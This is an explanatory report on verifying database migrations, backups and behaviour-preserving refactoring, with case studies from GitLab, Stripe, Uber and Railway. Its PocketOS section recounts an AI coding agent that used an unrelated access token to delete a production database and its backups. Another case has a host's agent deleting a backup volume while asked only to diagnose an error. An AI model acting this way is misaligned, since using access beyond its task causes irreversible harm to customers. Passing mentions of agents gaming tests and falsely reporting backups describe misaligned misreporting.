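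Schemas can also be tested with a round trip. *A Model-Driven Approach to Database Migration with a Unified Data Model* (2026) converts a schema made of tables to one made of documents and back, then records which elements survived, disappeared or appeared. It compares tables, columns, data types and integrity constraints, such as a rule that every order must belong to an existing customer. A migration can copy every row correctly but lose such a rule, which causes invalid data only when somebody enters an order for a customer who doesn't exist.

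### Proving that the programs still agree

Comparing tables doesn't show that the programs using them still give the same answers. Wang and colleagues built Mediator, a tool that tries to prove they do after a schema change. They treat two versions of an application as equivalent if every sequence of updates, followed by any query, gives the same result in both.

One Mediator example is an application that notifies patients about medical test results. The old version kept each subscriber's number, name and filter (which screens out irrelevant notices) in one table. The new version keeps the filters in a second table and gives each subscriber a reference to the right one. Mediator searches for a statement that connects the two databases. In this example, the statement is that the numbers and names are the same in both, and that matching subscribers to filters in the new tables gives back the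 old table. The second half is a g, written as a database query.

Mediator then has to prove three things:

1. The statement is true when both databases are empty.
2. If it is true before both versions carry out the same update, such as adding a subscriber, it is still true afterwards.
3. Whenever it is true, both versions answer every query alike.

This is Hoare's argument about loops, applied to updates instead of passes through a loop. If all three proofs succeed, no sequence of updates can make the versions disagree, a guarantee that no number of tests could provide.

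The tool succeeded on 20 of 21 pairs of programs, half of them from textbooks and tutorials and the rest from real web applications. The largest pair it proved had 263 updates and queries and took about two and a half minutes. Its one failure was a false alarm on a correct migration, because the connecting statement had a form the tool couldn't express.

The proofs cover less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues spent about three days translating the real applications by hand into a simplified language, and a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the program. They also assumed that the databases start empty, which is realistic if the migration enters the old data through the new application's own update functions. If a separate script copies the data, somebody still has to show that the connecting statement is true when the script finishes. The simplified language doesn't include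 a string column's maximum length, so Mediator probably wouldn't detect the shop's change from 50 characters to 30. A team that used it would still need to compare the data.

### Moving data while people use it

The simplest way to change a schema is to stop everything, change the database and the programs together, and start again. Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, calls this a "big bang". It requires downtime, and it isn't possible if some of the programs are apps on customers' phones, because nobody can make all customers update at once.

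The usual alternative is expand-and-contract, also called parallel change, which Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky. sysdesign-wiki's *Backward compatible database changes* (2026) summarises a six-step version from the database company PlanetScale. For the shop's names, the steps would be:

1. Add the new 30-character column next to the old one.
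2. Change the application so that it writes every new or edited name to both columns.
3. Copy the existing names into the new column, a step that engineers call a backfill.
4. Change the application so that it reads from the new column.
5. Stop writing to the old column.
6. Delete the old column.

Writing to both columns has to start before the backfill. Otherwise, if the script copies a customer's row at 10:00 and the customer changes their name at 10:05, the new column keeps the old name.

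Until the sixth step, every full name still exists. If the shop compares the two columns after the backfill and finds the 12 cut names, it can widen the new column and copy them again. After the sixth step, the shop can't make that comparison, because testing g(f(s)) = s requires s. None of the six steps compares the columns, so the plan has to add a comparison between the third and fourth steps.

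Engineers call the second step "dual writes". *Online Migrations at Scale* describes how Stripe used them to migrate hundreds of millions of subscription records. According to Willison's (2023) summary, Stripe wrote to both the old and new tables, switched the reads, then switched the writes, and removed the old data last. With dual writes, one write can succeed while the other fails, leaving the copies different. In Stripe's newer system, the application writes to only one place, and a separate service reads the database's log of changes and repeats each change in the new copy. Before moving any traffic, Stripe compares snapshots of both copies for completeness and correctness.

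Teams can also compare the old and new stores on live traffic. While customers still got their answers from the old stores, Uber sent the same requests to the new one and compared the responses. This tests the programs as well as the data, and Uber found several bugs that made the new store slow. But customers mostly ask for recent records, so the method gives little evidence about old ones. Uber therefore also compared the complete data offline, including 760 billion records in a single job. This comparison found missing records, and the engineers copied them and compared again until none were missing.

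The old copy is still useful after it has been compared with the new one. Uber switched to its new store over a few weeks. At first, if a record was missing from the new store, the service looked in the old one and logged the miss. The engineers investigated every logged case before they removed this fallback. They then kept the old data for about another month, took a final backup and deleted the table. Uber says the migration took two years and caused no outage.

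An old copy soon goes out of date if nobody updates it. Stripe avoids this by also copying changes from the new servers back to the old ones, so that it can return the traffic if something goes wrong. That only works while the old format can hold the new data. Stripe's subscription migration replaced one subscription per customer with several, and as soon as one customer bought a second, the old format couldn't store it. A cautious team would release such a feature only once it was sure that it wouldn't need to return to the old format.

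An agent's plan should therefore make "delete the old table" a separate step with its own approval and a stated condition, such as a full comparison without unexplained differences. A waiting period alone is weaker evidence. If the shop opens its tax records once a year, a month without reported problems doesn't show that they are intact. Taking a final backup before the deletion, as Uber did, helps only if somebody can restore it.

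## What does "back up" promise, and why must a restore test it?

To back up a database is to promise that its data can be recovered if the original is ever lost. A finished copy job is weak evidence that the promise will hold. It shows that a program wrote some data somewhere, but not that all the data is there or that anyone could turn it back into a working database.

Let s be the database at the moment of the backup and b the copy. Recoverability requires a restore procedure r such that r(b) = s. This resembles the condition for a lossless migration, except that r has to work after a loss, using only what survives. Besides the copy, r may need software, passwords and decryption keys. A copy might be enough to recover from a disk failure but useless after somebody deletes the whole hosting account. So a plan should name the losses that a backup has to survive, just as a plan to refactor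 should name the observers.

### The four parts of recoverability

A backup is complete if it contains everything the restored system needs. If a shop copies its invoices but not its customer table, it can recover the amounts owed but not who owes them.

A backup is consistent if it shows the whole database at one moment. Suppose a program copies the invoices at 02:00 and the payments at 02:10, and a customer places and pays for an order at 02:05. The backup then contains a payment but not its invoice. Each table was copied accurately, but the database was never in that state.

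A backup is readable if its owner can still open it and load it into a working system. An encrypted backup is unreadable if the only key was on the server that broke down.

A backup is independent if whatever destroys the original leaves the copy intact. A copy on the same disk survives a mistaken edit but not a disk failure.

Such faults can stay hidden for a long time. Railway, a hosting company, keeps its customers' databases on volumes, which work like disks. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a June 2026 support thread by mycal2, begins with a request to restore a dental website's empty production database from one of two April backups, each about 1.1 GB. Every attempt failed because of a bug in Railway's restore process. Staff assured the customer that both backups were intact, but five days later they reported that the data had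 disappeared before the oldest backup, so every backup was a copy of an empty database. Engineers rebuilt the records of nine dental practices from deleted data still physically on the disk, but they couldn't rebuild some photo galleries and opening hours.

If that account is right, the backups matched the database perfectly. Comparing the two would have found no difference, because both were empty.

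### How much may be lost, and for how long?

Even a perfect backup omits changes made after it was taken. The recovery point objective is the largest loss of recent data the owner accepts, measured in time. The recovery time objective is the longest time the owner accepts being without the system.

A nightly backup can leave a recovery point more than 24 hours old. Suppose a shop starts backing up its order database at 01:00 every night, and each backup takes two hours. If the database is lost at 02:59 on Wednesday, that night's backup is unfinished, and the newest complete one shows the database as it was at 01:00 on Tuesday. The shop loses almost 26 hours of orders.

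How long the owner keeps each backup also matters, because people don't always notice a loss at once. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If a shop has only the daily backups, and nobody notices until the 10th that a year of invoices was deleted on the 1st, every remaining backup dates from after the deletion.

### GitLab's missing backups

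On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to clear the data directory on a secondary database server but ran the command on the primary one. By the time the engineer stopped it, about 300 GB had gone. GitLab's staff then looked for a copy to restore. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what they found:

| Copy | State after the deletion | Reason |
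|---|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's online storage | No files | The export program was version 9.2 and the database version 9.6, so the export stopped with an error |
| Daily disk snapshots by the hosting provider | None for the database servers | Staff had assumed that the other methods were enough |
| Live replica on the secondary server | Empty | Engineers had cleared it while trying to repair it |
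| Daily snapshot for the test system | Almost 24 hours old | GitLab made it for testing, not for recovery |
| Manual snapshot for the test system | About six hours old | An engineer had wanted fresh data for a test that day |

The failed exports triggered warning emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication. Nobody regularly tested the backups because nobody was responsible for testing them.

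GitLab restored the manual snapshot and permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The recovery point was that recent only because of an unrelated test. The recovery took about 18 hours, nearly all of it spent copying data from slow disks at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, 18 hours is enough to copy roughly 490 GB. An owner can calculate the minimum recovery time in advance by dividing the amount of data by the copy speed.

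The surviving snapshots came from the only process in the table that GitLab exercised every day. Each night, GitLab loaded a snapshot into its test system, which was in effect a restore test, though that wasn't its purpose. GitLab had removed the webhooks (settings that make the service notify other programs when something happens) from the test copy to keep it from contacting anyone by accident. Engineers had to retrieve them from a second copy of the snapshot.

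Among its remedies, GitLab took snapshots every hour instead of every day, began work on automated restore tests and planned to appoint an owner for data durability.

### What NIST requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers backups in control CP-9 of its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. NIST also defines three baselines, sets of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage.

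The main text of CP-9, which appears in STIGViewer's *System Backup*, belongs to all three baselines. It tells organisations to back up user data, system data and documentation, and to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the copies. It doesn't mention testing, which NIST leaves to two additions:

- CP-9(1) requires organisations to test backups at a frequency they choose, to verify that the storage is reliable and the information intact. As an example, the discussion in *CP-9 System Backup* suggests decrypting a random sample of backup files and comparing them with the originals.
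- CP-9(2) requires them to restore selected functions of the system from a sample of the backup. According to myctrl.tools' *Test Restoration Using Sampling*, organisations may set the size of the sample by how much assurance they need.

Open Security Architecture lists the first addition under the moderate and high baselines and the second under high only. An organisation can therefore meet the low baseline without opening a backup, and the moderate one without starting a restored system. The first addition would probably have caught GitLab's problem, since there were no files to sample. It could easily miss an inconsistent backup, because each file might match its original even if the files are inconsistent with one another.

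Requirements for keeping backups independent are similarly limited. According to NIST Mapper, only the high baseline requires separate storage for critical information and transfer to another site, and no baseline requires two people to authorise deleting a backup. Under a related control, CP-10, organisations set recovery time and recovery point objectives.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

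1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it ran into credentials that didn't match.
2. It found an access token for Railway, PocketOS's host, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave its holder permission to delete volumes.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production database.
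4. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume's backups went with it, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but the mistake described here is much like the one GitLab's engineer made about which machine a command would affect.

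The backups were lost because, as Railway's documentation warns, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane called the arrangement "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". The newest backup he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, so its customers lost three months of reservations and new sign-ups. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

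Accounts that stop there describe a permanent loss. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* ends with PocketOS working from the old backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention a recovery. It is an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor.

But on Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote afterwards that the customer was running again "with all their data", though no outsider seems to have checked that all of it was recovered. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway keeps its own "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups.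 It adds that the deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, so some of them may have survived too.

Both Crane and Railway's chief executive say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The rental firms, though, waited from Friday afternoon to Sunday, about two days. PocketOS had an independent copy all along but didn't know about it and couldn't restore it without Railway.

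PocketOS's backups weren't independent of the original, because one request with one token could delete both. The agent hadn't been asked to make a backup and didn't falsely report making one. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but that its website didn't make clear which kind to choose. Railway's dashboard also delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent's request went through an older route that didn't. Railway has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups.

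Crane went too far when he wrote that copies kept with the volume protect against no failure that matters. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer had erased a database's contents with a mistaken command, but the volume was intact. The customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply marked as the solution said that Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of volumes, not commands inside a database, and that only backups the customer had set up could have undone the command. A copy kept with the volume would have been what the customer needed here.

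An agent can also delete data without first making a copy. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's own agent, asked to analyse a connection error, deleted a volume holding about 400 MB of database backups. This differs from a false report, in which an agent writes "backup complete" when the copy is missing or unusable. A false report doesn't require any intent to deceive. GitLab's staff, for example, sincerely believed that they had daily backups. An approver can guard against both kinds of error by asking for the result of a restore instead of the agent's word.

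### How to test a restore

For the shop's billing database, a restore test could go as follows:

1. When the backup starts, record some facts about the database at that moment, such as the number of invoices, their total value and a checksum for each table. The live database will have changed by the time anyone restores the copy, so comparing the copy with the live version would show differences that aren't errors.
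2. Start a clock and set up a scratch system, a temporary machine that can't reach the live database, customers or the payment provider. Otherwise the restored software might send old reminders or charge cards again.
3. Restore the backup using only what would survive the loss. If the person doing it has to fetch a password from the live server, the test has found a fault.
4. Compare the restored data with the recorded facts, and compare those with last week's. The second comparison would catch a backup of a database that was already empty.
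5. Run the billing software on the restored data. Open an old invoice, look up a customer and create a test order. Also check the next invoice number, because a database restored from last night's copy may reuse numbers that customers received today. GitLab skipped ahead by 100,000 in its numbering to avoid this.
6. Stop the clock, and compare the time taken and the age of the backup with the two objectives. Then delete the scratch system, since it contains real customer data.

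Some hosts make the second step difficult. Railway restores a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so customers can't load one from production into a separate test environment. To run this test, they would need another kind of copy, such as a regular export of the database to a different provider.

A successful restore test is evidence about one backup on one day. GitLab's exports failed because of a mismatch between software versions, which an upgrade can introduce. The owner should therefore repeat the test on a schedule and after each upgrade.

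The test also provides little evidence that the copy is independent of the original. PocketOS's backups might have passed all six steps on the morning of 24 April and still have disappeared that afternoon. To check independence, somebody has to list every account and token that can delete the original and see whether any of them can also delete the copy. They can also create a small volume with a backup, delete the volume and check whether the backup is still there.

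An agent about to migrate the customer table could then begin its plan with this step: "Back up the customer database to storage that my credentials cannot delete from. Restore it to a scratch system, compare the row counts and totals, and report the time taken. Do not start the migration unless the comparison passes." The person approving the plan can check each part of this step, and a finished copy job alone would not satisfy it.

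## How can behaviour preservation be checked, and what does each check prove?

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a program A that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "done", and a program B that prints "done" immediately. A and B behave alike exactly if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the result to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as producing the same invoices as the old billing module.

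The theorem still allows checkers that cover only some inputs, accept only some kinds of program or need help, and every practical check has at least one of these limits. Trying every input works only for very small programs. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer testing a million per second can try in about 72 minutes. If the function takes two such numbers, the same computer would need more than 580,000 years.

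Suppose the shop's billing module gives a 5% discount on orders of at least 100 items. While refactoring it, an agent writes "more than 100" instead. The old and new invoices differ only for orders of exactly 100 items.

### Running the tests that already exist

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. A pass proves that the new code gives the expected result on that input. Liang and colleagues point out that passing tests doesn't prove that two programs behave alike. If the shop's tests use orders of 1, 20 and 250 items, the agent's version passes them all.

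The great advantage of tests is that they work on large programs. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system that translated six programs from C, an older language in which memory errors are common, to Rust, a newer one designed to prevent them. One of them, awk, had 6,332 lines of C. Its translation took 36 hours, cost about $714 and passed all 279 test files.

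A failed test doesn't always prove that behaviour changed. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) notes that restructuring can invalidate tests, and that a failure doesn't always show where in the code the cause is. For example, a test may fail because it calls an internal function that the agent has merged into another. Somebody then has to check whether the program's behaviour, such as the invoices it produces, has also changed.

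A test can also pass because it doesn't check the part of the output that changed. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined the published output of 11 translation systems that use language models. One had translated "head", a command that prints the beginning of a file. The translated version lost 4,095 bytes of the file used in its acceptance test, but the test sent the output to a special device instead of checking it. Another system's test of a poker program printed a failure message but exited with the success code, and the system checked only the exit code.

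All 11 systems had published translations that contained defects, 160 in total. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, and for 81 of these the check had never compared the original program with its translation on an input that exposed the defect. A language model helped to sort the defects, so the total may be slightly off, but Hassnain had an input that demonstrated each one.

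A team can measure how well its checks catch bugs by planting some on purpose, a technique called mutation testing. The team makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as "at least" to "more than", and counts how many fail the checks. Hassnain also did this for the re-testing programs, which caught 91% of the planted bugs in one system's code but only 20% in another's, mostly because the inputs never reached the buggy code. Only one of the 34 translators in the survey is reported to have had its check tested this way.

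### Recording what the old program does

A tester can write a characterisation test without knowing the right outputs. The tester runs the old program on a set of inputs and saves the outputs, which the new program must then reproduce. The shop could use all of last year's orders as inputs. Real orders are useful because people like round numbers, so somebody probably ordered exactly 100 items.

A pass proves that the two versions agree on the recorded inputs. A mismatch proves that the output changed, provided the old program gives the same output every time. The new output may still be right, because the recording also preserves the old program's bugs. In one of Hassnain's cases, the Rust translation was right and the C original was wrong, but the difference still counted as a defect because the translation was supposed to preserve the C program's behaviour.

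Most of the effort goes into deciding how to compare the outputs. If each invoice shows when it was printed, an exact comparison fails for every order. RustMap, one of the 11 systems, compared the complete logs of its translated programs with the originals, and the logs differed for every program, so the comparison was not useful. After Hassnain standardised spacing, capitalisation and decimal precision, 13 of 93 small programs turned out to have real defects, including a Roman-numeral program that read MCmxC as 1000.

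The same system, RustMap, was too lenient with a file compressor. It repaired each compressed file with a recovery tool before checking whether the file could be opened. Every file began with 5,000 zero bytes, so the ordinary command for opening such files would have rejected it.

### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing generates many inputs, runs the old and new versions of the code on each, and compares the outputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program, and found many changes in behaviour, about a fifth of which the existing tests had missed. A difference on a valid input proves that behaviour changed, because anybody can run both versions on that input again, but agreement on all the generated inputs is only statistical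 evidence that behaviour was preserved.

If the two versions differ on a fraction p of the inputs, n independent random inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the fuzzer picks order sizes uniformly at random between 1 and 10,000. The discount mistake then affects 1 input in 10,000, and 2,000 inputs all miss it with probability 0.9999^2000, or about 82%.

| Share of inputs that differ (p) | Chance that 1,000 inputs miss it | Chance that 2,000 inputs miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
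|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Almost 0 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | About 3 million |

Nobody knows p in advance, but the test results can put an upper limit on it. The last column is always about 3 divided by p, so if 2,000 random inputs produce no difference, the team can be about 95% confident that p is below 3 in 2,000. Within that limit, a shop with a million orders a year could still send up to 1,500 wrong invoices in that time, even if the fuzzer's orders resemble the real ones.

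The chance that a fuzzer exposes a change in behaviour depends on how it chooses its inputs. A fuzzer that picks prices to the cent would soon reveal that an agent had moved the rounding, but one that picks only multiples of five cents never would. Syzygy is another of the systems that Hassnain re-tested. Its paper reports that the translated compressor passed a million random inputs, but all of them were at least 10 characters long, and the translation went wrong on the empty input.

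Coverage-guided fuzzers can find mistakes with far fewer inputs than purely random ones. They record which parts of the code each input runs, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and make small changes to them. Suppose a mistake affects only orders that meet three nested conditions, and a random order meets each of them 1 time in 100. A random order then meets all three 1 time in a million, so random fuzzing needs about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of finding the mistake. A guided fuzzer finds an order that meets the first condition after about 100 tries. It keeps this order and varies it until a variation also meets the second condition, then does the same for the third. Many variations undo earlier progress, but a few thousand inputs may still be enough.

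This doesn't help with the discount mistake, because an order of 100 items runs only lines that other orders have already run. But some fuzzers also record the values a program compares its input with, so they would try 100.

Much of the work in fuzzing is getting valid inputs. In *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), a language model writes a generator that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into suitable inputs, such as a sorted list for a search function. The tool tries the generator on 100 byte sequences before using it, and by default it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds. In an experiment with 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, it detected every pair that differed because of a planted edit. It detected 92% of the differing pairs in which a person or a model had written the second program separately. Three language models that judged the same pairs without running the programs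 detected between 51% and 82%. DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a change in what a program writes to a file.

### Refactoring engines

The refactoring engine behind an editor's menu commands checks preconditions like Opdyke's before it makes an edit. If the preconditions and the engine are correct, the edit preserves behaviour on every input. The check takes a few seconds, but the engine can make only the changes the menu offers.

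A refactoring engine's refusal doesn't prove that a change is unsafe, because even a safe engine has to refuse some correct changes. According to *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers*, the preconditions in real engines can also be too weak to stop incorrect changes.

Researchers therefore began to test the engines. The review *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) describes SafeRefactor, a tool for Java programs. It identifies the parts of a program affected by a refactoring, generates tests for them and runs the tests on both versions. If a test passes on one version and fails on the other, the behaviour has changed. If no test does, SafeRefactor reports that the refactoring preserved behaviour, but this isn't proof because the generated tests could miss a change.

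Researchers had found dozens of bugs in refactoring engines by 2012, and they have found more since. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) extended SafeRefactor's Python version with a language model that reads each edit and flags suspicious ones. Among 217 refactorings that Python tools had apparently completed successfully, this method found 13 distinct bugs, 12 of which the tools' developers accepted. The paper recommends the method for finding bugs but not for certifying that there are none.

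Such bugs are usually easy to demonstrate once found. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) includes 41 refactorings that changed behaviour, and a single small test exposes each one. In one case, the refactored program printed 20 instead of 10.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true, or proves that there are none. To compare two versions of the billing module, a tool translates both into formulas and has the solver search for an order for which their totals differ. For the discount mistake, it would return an order of 100 items. If the solver proves that no such order exists, the versions agree on every input that the formulas cover.

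The formulas may not cover every case, though, because a loop can run any number of times and the tool writes out only a fixed number of passes, such as 14. If the billing module goes through an order item by item, the check covers only orders of up to 14 items and misses the discount mistake. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in Alive2, a widely used tool that checks changes made by LLVM, the software behind many compilers. Alive2 also handles only one size of number at a time, such as 32 or 64 bits, and can run out of time on long or complicated code. Of 30 correct changes without loops, it proved 20 and timed out on the other 10.

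*RustAssure* (2025) gets its formulas from symbolic execution instead of translating the whole program at once. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and collects a formula for each path through the code. This can take hours for a small library, because the number of paths grows quickly.

A solver can also report a pass without comparing the two programs' results. VERT, another C-to-Rust system, used a bounded checker on its translations. Hassnain found that in all 90 passes in VERT's records, a set-up mistake had kept the checker from reaching the comparison step. One of these translations was supposed to compute hexagonal numbers. For n = 3, the C program gives 15 and the Rust program gives 9. Planting a bug in a translation would have revealed the problem, because the check would have passed the buggy version too.

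### Using the old version as the specification

Verifying a program normally requires a specification, which few programs have. Regression verification uses the old version instead. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls* (2022) describes the usual method, in which a tool writes a small program that calls both versions on the same input and asserts that the results match, and then verifies that program. Equivalence is still undecidable, but researchers believe closely related programs are easier to compare in practice. If both versions of the billing module call the same unchanged function to look up a tax rate, the tool can assume that the function returns the same result for the same input, without analysing it.

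A refactoring often has to leave only certain results unchanged. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, distinguish three standards:

- Full equivalence requires both versions to finish on the same inputs and give the same results, old bugs included.
- Partial equivalence compares the versions only on inputs where the old one finishes.
- Conditional equivalence compares them only where the old version had a stated property, such as running without memory errors.

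Their example is a function that shrinks a box by a fixed margin. The old version fails to reduce the height, and the new one corrects this. If the calling program reads only the width, the correction doesn't affect it, but a full comparison would still report a difference.

In their tool, a language model proposes a contract for the old function, such as "the new width is the old width minus 2", which leaves out the height. A verifier proves that the old function meets the contract, then uses the contract in place of the old code when it checks the new version. If the model proposes a false contract, the verifier rejects it. Writing the contract is a formal version of naming the observers, since it has to cover only what the calling program reads.

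A failure may be a false alarm, because the contract can allow results that the old function never produces. A pass holds only if both versions finish, so it does not rule out a new version that runs forever. Charalambous and colleagues tested the checker on 272 pairs of C programs, 125 of them labelled "not equivalent". It never reported a non-equivalent pair as equivalent, and it found nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as equivalent.

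Writing the contracts was harder. Depending on the language model, the verifier accepted contracts for 71–78% of 51 programs, each about 20 lines long. It accepted contracts for three to five of six functions from a parser of more than 1,000 lines.

### Translation validation

Translation validation checks each result after it is produced, by whatever means, whereas a refactoring engine relies on rules that somebody judged safe in advance. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), the researchers who introduced translation validation demonstrated it on one program, which a compiler had translated from the language Signal to C. The method also suits language models, because nobody can prove in advance that a model's output will always be correct.

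Some C operations, such as adding 1 to the largest possible signed integer, have undefined behaviour, which means that the language standard allows the program to do anything. A translation of such a program has no single behaviour to match, so validators usually prove refinement instead of equivalence. Refinement requires the new program to give the same result wherever the old program's result is defined, but lets it do anything where the old program's behaviour is undefined. If the C program has no undefined behaviour and always gives the same output for the same input, refinement is the same as equivalence.

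Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, had a language model translate 519 C programs and then had AI agents prove the translations correct. Their tool, R2C2, works as follows:

1. It compiles both programs into LLVM's intermediate language, so that it can compare them in the same terms.
2. An agent matches the arguments of the two programs. For instance, C may use a pointer and a length where Rust uses a single list.
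3. A second agent writes a proof that the two programs stay in step. For a loop, it has to find a loop invariant that relates the two programs.
4. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the result. It rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust the agent.
5. If the agent concludes that no proof exists, it proposes an input on which the programs differ, and R2C2 runs both to confirm it.

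R2C2 proved 486 translations correct for all valid inputs and any number of loop passes. It reported differences in 26 more, of which three were real errors. The other 23 were false alarms, in which undefined behaviour in the C program had become defined in the intermediate language, so a person has to review each reported difference. The tool failed on the remaining seven because they used features it didn't support.

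One of the real errors appears only when a text has more than four billion characters. The C program stores the length in a variable too small to hold it, so it reads only the first few characters, while the Rust program carries on to the end and crashes. Few fuzzers would try such an input. The other two errors appear only when the computer runs out of memory, and Kim, Ryu and Hong concede that some people would call those translations correct.

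On the same translations, VERT's checks passed 158 and RustAssure's passed 147. VERT also reported false differences in 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct. In 65 cases, it had tested a function on invalid input, such as an array with the wrong length.

### How far do proofs reach in model-written code?

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave agents functions written in Lean, a language for both running programs and proving statements about them. The agents had to write a faster version of each function and prove that it gives the same result for every input. An agent that knows the test inputs can pass a test suite by storing the right answers, but that doesn't work when it must prove the result for every input. One successful rewrite replaced an exponential-time search with a table of intermediate results.

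The table below shows what such studies have achieved. In the last row people wrote the programs, and models wrote only the proofs.

| Study | Code | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RustAssure* | Rust translations of C libraries, by four models from 2024 or earlier | Single functions | Judged 71–80% equivalent, depending on the model |
| Kim, Ryu and Hong | Rust translations of 519 C programs | 13 lines on average, 154 at most | Proved 486 (94%) |
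| Ye and colleagues | Faster versions of 189 Lean functions | Single functions | Proved 156 (83%) |
| Ye and colleagues | Faster functions inside 17 applications | Single functions | Proved 92 rewrites |
| Liao and colleagues | 148 compiler transformations | Short fragments | Proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of 74 incorrect ones |

The proofs are quick and cheap for small programs. R2C2 took an average of 23 minutes and $2.91 per program, with medians of 13 minutes and $1.09. But time and cost rise with program length and the number of loops, and one program with three nested loops took more than five hours and cost $44. The largest program that Kim, Ryu and Hong tried was an image compression library with 312 lines of C, and the proofs for its two public functions took 12.6 and 7 hours. The library is about a twentieth of the size of awk, which its translators checked only with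 tests.

Proofs can cover much larger programs if people organise the work carefully. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved its core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents in parallel. They audited the translated definitions and theorems before the agents rebuilt the proofs. The order matters because the checker can accept a proof of a mistranslated theorem.

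Every proof also depends on something it doesn't prove. Ye and colleagues had translated their 17 applications into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. The agents proved that the faster functions match the Lean versions, but only differential testing connects the Lean versions to the original programs. The study also left out operations such as reading files, whose behaviour Lean doesn't define. R2C2 relies on its own descriptions of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions, and a mistake in one could allow a false claim to be proved.

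A proof also applies only to the version of the program that was proved. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) points out that a later refactoring can break a proof even if it preserves the program's behaviour, and tests this on 458 refactored programs. Test and fuzzer results likewise apply only to the version checked. FLOURINE, another of the systems that Hassnain re-tested, had a fuzzer that rejected every defective file Hassnain found in its published collection. The defective files were there because FLOURINE's makers had published 20 first attempts instead of the later versions that the fuzzer had accepted.

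## How often do AI agents change behaviour when they refactor?

Five studies published in 2026 tested AI models or agents on refactoring tasks. The best performer failed 6% of the tasks in one study and 59% in another. A sixth study examined changes that agents had proposed to real projects and found a possible break in about 7% of the files the agents had refactored. The figures differ so much mainly because the studies count different things as failures. Some failures are changes in behaviour, but others are code that doesn't compile or unfinished work.

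### Short programs, compared on thousands of inputs

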